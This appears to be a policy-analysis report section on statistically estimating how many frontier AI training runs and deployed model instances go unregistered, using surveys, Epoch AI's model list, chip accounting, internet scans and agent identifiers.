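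The range of 31 to 51 includes the true total of 39 only because the survey is so small. If the regulator surveyed all 33 reachable runs, it would report exactly 33 and rule out the correct answer. If the state project had carried out 25 runs, the true total would be 58, which is outside even the range of 31 to 51.

State projects are a serious gap in the count because governments can hide things that companies cannot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, describes states as the actors most likely to run large concealed facilities and points out that they can keep surveillance aircraft out of their airspace. A military project may also be exempt from registration. In that case the regulator can leave it out of the total, but should then describe the result as a count of civilian runs.

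A survey that accepts one answer per company can also miss runs at known companies, even if they want to cooperate. The compliance officer who fills in the survey may not know about a run that the research team abandoned after three weeks, or one that the team plans to keep for internal use.

### False answers and refusals

In a survey of ten runs, one of them unregistered, a single lie could reduce the estimated number of unregistered runs to zero. If the developer of that run said it was registered, the registered share in the survey would be 100 per cent.

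Anonymity would not offer developers much protection. With only a dozen of them, the date and size of a run could be enough to identify who carried it out. Randomised response would protect them better but would make the estimate far less precise. For ten runs, Warner's design with a 70 per cent chance of the direct question would give the registered share a standard error of about 37 percentage points, compared with 9.5 if the question were always asked directly.

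Registration and survey response are also likely to be correlated. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign a voluntary code seem more likely both to notify the Commission and to answer a survey about it. The method estimates U/θ, so if registered runs were three times as likely as unregistered ones to appear in the survey, an estimate of three unregistered runs would mean there were actually nine or ten.

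An average response ratio has limited use here. If one company carried out all three unregistered runs and refused to answer, the survey would find none, and no finite value of θ would correct the estimate.

### Epoch AI's list of large models

Public evidence can partly replace the developers' own answers. To compile its list, Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading laboratories, high scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from companies known to have enough chips, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find less familiar developers, it looked for models scoring at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. For Chinese models it used a lower bar, checking any that outscored models known to be just under the threshold.

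Epoch then had to estimate how much compute each model had used. If the developer has published enough detail, this is simple. *Thomson* gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching Epoch's figure.

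Many companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate a model's training compute. Epoch estimates the compute of their language models from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

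Epoch tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and then estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. An error of 2.2 times is enough to move some models across the threshold. Epoch puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if that were 2.2 times too high, the true figure would be about 7 × 10²⁴. The method does not work for reasoning models or video generators, so Epoch judged those by their quality and by how many chips their developers had.

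The list has 33 models, and Epoch labels only nine of the compute estimates high-precision. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. If all 22 and the 33 listed models were above the threshold, the count would be 55.

The published count was still 33 in late November 2026, but the newest models on the list date from around mid-2025. The list omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The current number is therefore probably well above 33, but no newer count of similar quality appears to exist.

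Even an up-to-date list would have other gaps. Epoch's database requires reliable documentation that a model exists, and less prominent models can take months to appear. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) confirms that models nobody has publicly revealed are missing. Epoch expects the largest models to become known but is less sure about smaller ones. This difference is becoming more important because Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run at the threshold no longer attracts the attention it did when GPT-4 came out.

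A regulator could use such a list in place of a survey. Suppose its registry has 30 models, and an up-to-date list for the same country and period has 33, of which 28 are registered. The registered share of the list is 85 per cent, so the estimated total is 30 divided by 0.85, or just over 35. The two lists together already name 35 models, so the estimate implies that almost no others exist. The comparison would also help with enforcement, since it identifies five unregistered models by name without relying on their developers' honesty. But a model that its developer never released would be missing from the public list and perhaps from the registry too, so the small remainder does not indicate how many secret runs there are.

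### Forecasts of how many there should be

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted the number of released models above 10²⁵ FLOP through 2028. They first projected the world's total AI compute, with a median growth rate of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of that year's training compute.

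The simulation draws models of each size until the compute allotted to that size runs out. It repeats this 1,000 times with different assumptions, including the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. If that share is small, more developers have enough compute to train a similar model, and the count rises.

| End of year | Lower end of 90% range | Median | Upper end |
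|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so its count of 33 can't be fairly compared with the forecast range of 51 to 119 for the end of 2026. Halfway between the forecast's medians for 2024 and 2025 is 34, so the forecast seems to have been about right up to mid-2025. Checking it properly for 2026 would require a newer count.

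Even that agreement is weaker than it looks. Kumar and Manning based their forecasting model on Epoch's database, so both figures would omit the same undisclosed AI models. Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within their 90 per cent ranges, but this was not an independent check because they had used data from those years to build the forecasting model.

The forecast for 2028 is sensitive to how developers divide their compute. In one alternative scenario, where smaller models get a larger share than in the past, the median rises from 165 to 359, with a range of 205 to 637. Kumar and Manning also warn that their database leaves out less notable models, which makes their medians more likely to be too low.

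If a regulator had 30 models registered at the end of 2026, the forecast would exceed its registry count by 47, or by anywhere from 21 to 89. Most of these extra models could be legitimately unregistered, because the forecast covers the whole world and includes models that developers never offered in the regulator's country. The forecast also excludes unreleased models, which are the ones the regulator is least likely to find by other means.

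### Counting chips instead of runs

Developers can keep a training run secret more easily than they can hide the purchase of tens of thousands of chips. Compute accounting starts from the number of chips in existence and calculates how many large runs they could support.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

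A rough bound follows if each of these million chips is about as fast as an H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. *Thomson* assumes that chips achieve 30 per cent of their top speed in practice. A year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of runs of 10²⁵ FLOP that the untraced chips could complete in a year is:

(10⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ÷ 10²⁵ ≈ 950

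If the chips ran at their full speed, which is unrealistic, the figure would be about 3,150. Either number is far too high to help a regulator tell whether three or 30 runs are missing. The method is more informative about very large runs. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, the size of Grok 4, the same chips could complete only about 19 a year at normal efficiency, and fewer if their owners had spread them across many sites.

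Location matters because a run needs many chips working together. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be and still be recognisable in satellite images. The table combines their findings with the time a data centre of each size would need for one run of 10²⁵ FLOP, again at 30 per cent of top speed.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Time for one run | Visibility from above |
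|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 39 days | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 year | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 years | Fits in a shipping container |

A developer with 10,000 chips could therefore finish a run in under six weeks at a site of about the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A developer could instead use 2,000 chips for about six months and probably escape notice.

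Splitting a run between sites makes it even harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could combine distant clusters of 5,000 chips, and recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards. Two such clusters could complete a run in roughly the same 39 days if the connection between them did not slow the work, and each would use only half the power that satellites can reliably spot. Governments have better tools than outside researchers for finding these runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, then send inspectors to suspected sites.

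Sales records could also supply a better sampling frame for the survey. Epoch AI's tracing covers 78 per cent of the chips but does not necessarily cover 78 per cent of the runs, because owners often rent their chips to others. Epoch estimates that five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. The survey would have to ask chip owners to name their largest customers and then ask those customers about their runs.

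Some chips are easy to find but belong to developers who would probably ignore a foreign regulator. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Another American site has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 must have at least that many and the Huawei site at least 49,000. The Huawei site could therefore complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about eight days, but outsiders can't tell what it has trained just by measuring its capacity.

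The bound of 950 also leaves out runs on chips whose owners are known, and these could be far more numerous. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI had combined computing power equivalent to 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, six times the untraced stock. A tenth of OpenAI's share could support about 165 runs a year of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Total computing power is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

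For known developers, a regulator could account for computing use one company at a time. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s, which can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 30 per cent of their top speed. According to its records, it used 3 × 10²⁷ for registered training runs and 5 × 10²⁷ for serving customers. The remaining 1.5 × 10²⁷ would be enough for up to 150 unregistered runs, although most of it probably went to small experiments. The regulator could ask for the logs of the largest jobs in that remainder and count those that passed the threshold, instead of estimating the number.

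## Counting deployed model instances

An instance is one running copy of a model, serving requests or acting as an agent. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the developer can then start a copy in minutes, run thousands at once and stop any of them when the work is done. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's rough figure of 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel. Such estimates divide the available compute by the amount one copy needs, so they give the number of copies that could run rather than the number actually running.

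A count limited to the leading laboratories could miss many instances. A few large companies run many of these copies, which should make them easier to count, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

It can also be unclear who should report an instance. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that this takes up to about 25 per cent as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch is not sure whether OpenAI's published capacity includes it. If OpenAI ran 100 copies and Microsoft ran 25, and OpenAI reported every copy of its models while Microsoft reported every copy on its servers, the registry would count 150 instead of 125. If each company left Microsoft's 25 copies for the other to report, the registry would count 100.

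### Choosing a unit

One copy of a model can answer many people at once. If a server holds one copy that is handling 50 conversations, counting running copies gives one instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) treats a single chat session as an instance, so its definition would give 50. The best unit depends on what the regulator wants to know.

| Unit | Policy question |
|---|---|
| Deployments | Which services should inspectors check? |
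| Copies running at one moment | How many copies would operators have to stop in an emergency? |
| Copies started in a period | How many records would a tracking scheme have to handle? |
| Instance-hours | How often does harm occur per hour of operation? |

A deployment is a service that one operator runs for one purpose, such as a bank's customer chatbot, however many copies of the model it uses. Instance-hours are the total running time of all copies, and would serve the same purpose as miles driven for self-driving cars. However, they count an idle hour the same as a busy one.

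For questions about jobs, the amount of work models do may matter more than the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates 7 million digital workers by dividing the tokens a company's models process in a day by the number a person "processes" while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate depends heavily on the figure used for a person. For example, a trillion tokens a day would equal 10 million workers at 100,000 tokens each, but only 5 million at 200,000.

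### Stocks and flows

The number of copies running at one moment is a stock, and the number that operators start in a period is a flow. If the stock is steady, a formula from queueing theory called Little's law connects the two:

copies running = starts per hour × average duration in hours

If operators start 1,000 copies an hour and each lasts six minutes, 100 are running at any moment. At that rate, operators start 8.76 million copies a year.

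Suppose that none of these short-lived copies are registered, but that the same country also has registered assistants. Operators start ten of these assistants an hour, and each runs for 30 hours. The registered share then depends on the unit being counted.

| Unit | Registered | Unregistered | Registered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at one moment | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Copies started in a year | 87,600 | 8,760,000 | 1% |
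| Instance-hours in a year | 2,628,000 | 876,000 | 75% |

A survey taken on one day would find 75 per cent of copies registered. If the regulator divided a year's 87,600 registered starts by that share, it would estimate 29,200 unregistered starts, but the true number would be 8.76 million. The estimate is too low because a one-day survey is far more likely to catch a registered copy that runs for 30 hours than an unregistered one that runs for six minutes. Dividing the 300 registered copies running at the time of the survey by 75 per cent would correctly give a total of 400 copies running at that time. To estimate the year's starts, the regulator would need to know what share of copies are registered when they start.

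A count over many months can be much larger than a count on a single day. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models on one's own hardware. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 on a single day. Of the servers in *Silent Brothers*, 36 per cent appeared only once, while the most persistent 13 per cent accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all sightings.

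If a registry listed only that persistent 13 per cent, or about 22,800 servers, a survey on a typical day would find about 76 per cent of servers registered. The multiplier method would then give a total of 30,000, with 7,200 unregistered. But over the whole period SentinelLABS found about 152,000 servers that would not be on the registry. Some of those may be the same machine counted again at a new internet address, so the direct count could be too high.

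### A few operators with most of the instances

A survey of operators also has to cope with their very different sizes. Suppose each operator registers either all of its instances or none, and size makes no difference to which it does. An operator with m instances contributes to the registered share in proportion to m, so the variance of the share is P(1 − P) times the sum of m² divided by the square of the sum of m. For n surveyed operators, this works out as:

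Var(P) ≈ (1 + CV²) × P(1 − P)/n

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of the number of instances per operator, not of cluster sizes as before. If it is 5, the variance of the estimate is 26 times what it would be with operators of equal size, so 520 respondents give only the precision that 20 would give if operators were equal. With a registered share of 60 per cent, the relative standard error of the unregistered number rises from 9 to 46 per cent.

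A CV of about 5 is plausible. It would result if 1 per cent of operators ran half of all instances, as in a hypothetical country where ten large operators have 5,000 instances each and 1,000 small ones have 50 each. A random sample of 110 of these operators would have nearly a one-in-three chance of including none of the large ones, and the estimate would then omit half of the country's instances.

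The usual remedy is to survey every large operator and a random sample of the rest. Suppose nine of the ten large operators have registered, along with 300 of the 1,000 small ones. The researchers survey all ten large operators and learn, with no sampling error, that 5,000 of their instances are unregistered. Small operators have 15,000 instances on the registry, and in a random sample of 100 small operators, 30 per cent would on average be registered. The multiplier method then gives 35,000 unregistered instances among small operators and 40,000 overall. The standard error is about 7,200, compared with roughly 32,000 if the researchers had instead drawn 110 operators at random from the whole country.

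The count only works if the large operators answer the survey. If one refused, the researchers could not replace it with another of the same size, and they would need its logs or an estimate of its instances based on its chip capacity. The registry also has to record each operator's size.

### Usage logs and downloads

Companies that host models for others can usually count the instances they run, since they need to log usage to bill customers and assign work to their chips. A regulator with access to those logs needs no multiplier for these instances. The logs are less useful for counting deployments, because a customer might run several services through one account or split a single service across several accounts.

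Outsiders see only fragments of this information. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) use monthly lists of the ten most-used open models, ranked by tokens processed, from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because it has a limited range of users and its figures over-represent models that are hard to get elsewhere. Token counts also do not measure the number of copies, since one busy copy can process more tokens than a hundred idle ones.

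When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, no company has a complete log of how the model is used. The closest substitute is the number of downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues, whose data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, count at most one download per user per day. Lambert and Brand use a looser definition and count any request for a model's files.

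Neither definition gives the number of instances. A company can download a model once and run thousands of copies, while automated software can download the same model every day without anybody using it. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small, old model called OPT-125M. To reduce these distortions, they often count only downloads within a year of a model's release.

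Lambert and Brand found that downloads and other measures of use show similar trends, but the rankings can differ. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together accounted for 58 per cent of open-model tokens in January. Downloads could help a regulator judge which models are spreading fastest, but they can't replace the registry or the survey because they don't show who deployed a model or whether anyone registered it.

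### Scanning the internet for model servers

Scans can find some of the people who run downloaded models, because a server open to the internet responds to anyone. Several teams have searched for Ollama servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a similar one. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by an anonymous newsletter writer called insecurestack, repeated Cisco's query seven months later. The most recent count is from the security company Rapid7, reported in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026).

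| Date | Source | Search tool | Ollama servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | FOFA | 155,423 |
| September 2025 | Cisco | Shodan | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Its own scan | 21,100 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| November 2026 | Cornelißen | Rapid7's scan | 7,675 |

The two counts from September 2025 differ by a factor of almost 19, so the result depends heavily on the search tool. The 22-fold rise in the Shodan figures is also partly due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Using these counts to measure growth could show either a rapid rise or a steep fall, depending on which two are compared.

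Some of the servers are not real deployments. Censys concluded that about half of its 21,100 servers were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. It removed them, leaving 10,600, of which only 1,500 answered a simple question. Hou and colleagues searched for 15 kinds of software and found 320,102 services, but traced 6,206 of them to two internet addresses. Their total also includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that people often use without a language model.

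A server may also be running no model, or several. When insecurestack checked 254 servers in the EU, only 8 to 12 per cent had a model loaded in memory at any given time. At that rate, about 2,500 of 25,000 servers would have one loaded. But SentinelLABS found a group of 5,000 highly available servers that ran an average of 1.8 models each, or about 9,000 in total. A server's list of models can also be unreliable, because strangers can add to it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied.

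Scans miss far more than they wrongly include, though nobody knows how much more. Cornelißen explains that Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless the user changes the settings. A scan therefore covers only the minority of users who opened their server to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. The security firm Intruder found its targets by searching public records of website certificates for names that begin with terms such as "ai" or "llm". That approach misses any server with an unrelated name.

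Broader scans have a different weakness, which is that they also count supporting software. Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 in October 2025, but *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) points out that most of this software was supporting software. The largest group, with 113,926 servers, ran n8n, which automates office tasks with or without AI. The figure closest to a count of agents comes from *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026), which reports more than 54,000 exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

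A scan could replace the survey for publicly reachable servers, but it can't replace the registry. Researchers would draw servers at random from the scan, identify their operators and look them up in the registry. Identifying the operators is the hardest step. SentinelLABS could not classify even the network type of up to 19 per cent of the servers it found, and insecurestack notes that a student's project looks the same from outside as a company's customer service system.

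Suppose researchers sample 100 servers and identify the operators of 81, of which 40 are registered. Anywhere from none to all of the other 19 could be registered, so the registered share of the sample is between 40 and 59 per cent. If the registry lists 1,000 servers, this range implies between about 700 and 1,500 unregistered ones, before allowing for sampling error.

Dependence would probably push the estimate up here. Operators careful enough to register are also more likely to close their servers to strangers, so the scan would find too few registered servers.

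### Business surveys

National statistics offices already ask random samples of companies whether they use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In the EU, 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives national figures from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

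These surveys count firms, and a firm may have no deployments of its own or hundreds. An accountant who uses a chatbot subscription counts as a user but has deployed nothing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions.

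Asking workers gives a higher figure still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. This figure is best compared with the 32 per cent, since both give large employers more weight. Part of the remaining gap may come from employees who use AI without their managers' knowledge. A survey of managers would miss any deployments those employees had set up.

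Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use in "producing goods or services"; it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A regulator comparing results from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new wording for growth in AI use.

Of these sources, business surveys are the best candidates for estimating the registered share, because they sample at random from a nearly complete list of companies. AI use is also common enough to make this affordable. A sample of 5,000 American firms would include about 900 AI users, although fewer would have deployments to report. The statistics office would need to add two questions, asking how many AI services the firm offers to the public and how many of them are registered. The survey would still miss operators that company registers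 usually leave out, such as hobbyists and foreign operators.

### Agent identifiers

Several researchers have proposed giving each AI agent an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a unique identifier for each instance, possibly linked to information such as safety certificates. If operators had to report every identifier they issued, a regulator could use the number reported as its registry count.

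The number of instances counted would depend on the rules for issuing identifiers. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give a short-lived agent a new identifier every time it runs, even if it lasts only seconds, and would give each copy its own. An agent that runs once an hour and makes two copies of itself each time would use 72 identifiers a day, though its owner might reasonably describe it as one agent. The regulator would therefore be counting each time an agent or copy starts, and would have to compare that total with a survey of starts.

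Merging reports from different companies could cause further errors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work across the internet. If two companies each had an agent with the local identifier 17, a program that removed duplicates would wrongly count them as one. Thieves could also use a stolen identifier for their own agents, which would then look registered.

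Websites could help with the survey by recording what share of agent visits come from agents with an identifier, but this may differ from the share of agents that have one. If one registered agent made 90 visits and nine unregistered agents made ten between them, 90 per cent of visits would come from registered agents, but only 10 per cent of the agents would be registered. To count agents, the websites would need to recognise repeat visits by those without identifiers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that an internet address may not reliably identify an instance.

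### Populations suited to a multiplier estimate

The method is easiest to defend for public deployments of one kind in one country, such as customer-service chatbots on company websites. These usually stay online for months, so a registry count and a survey from the same week should describe the same population. Researchers can find them and check whether they are registered without relying on the operators' answers, if each chatbot displays its registration number or the registry lists its web address. China's register of applications already lists services of roughly this kind.

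In an invented example, a country's registry lists 900 chatbots on business websites. Researchers visit business websites chosen at random from a large web index, without knowing what fraction of the country's sites the index covers. They find 200 different chatbots, 150 of them registered. The registered share is 75 per cent, so the estimated total is 1,200, of which 300 are unregistered. If the 200 were a simple random sample of chatbots, the 95 per cent interval for the unregistered number would be about 200 to 400.

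The index has to include registered and unregistered chatbots at the same rate, but it doesn't have to be complete. If it over-represents large companies, the researchers should make a separate estimate for each size of company. They should also leave out chatbots that require a customer login, and remove them from the registry count too.

Many websites probably buy their chatbots from the same suppliers, who may handle registration for all their customers. If the 200 chatbots came from 40 suppliers with five each, and the correlation in registration within a supplier were 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The interval would then widen to about 130 to 470 unregistered chatbots.
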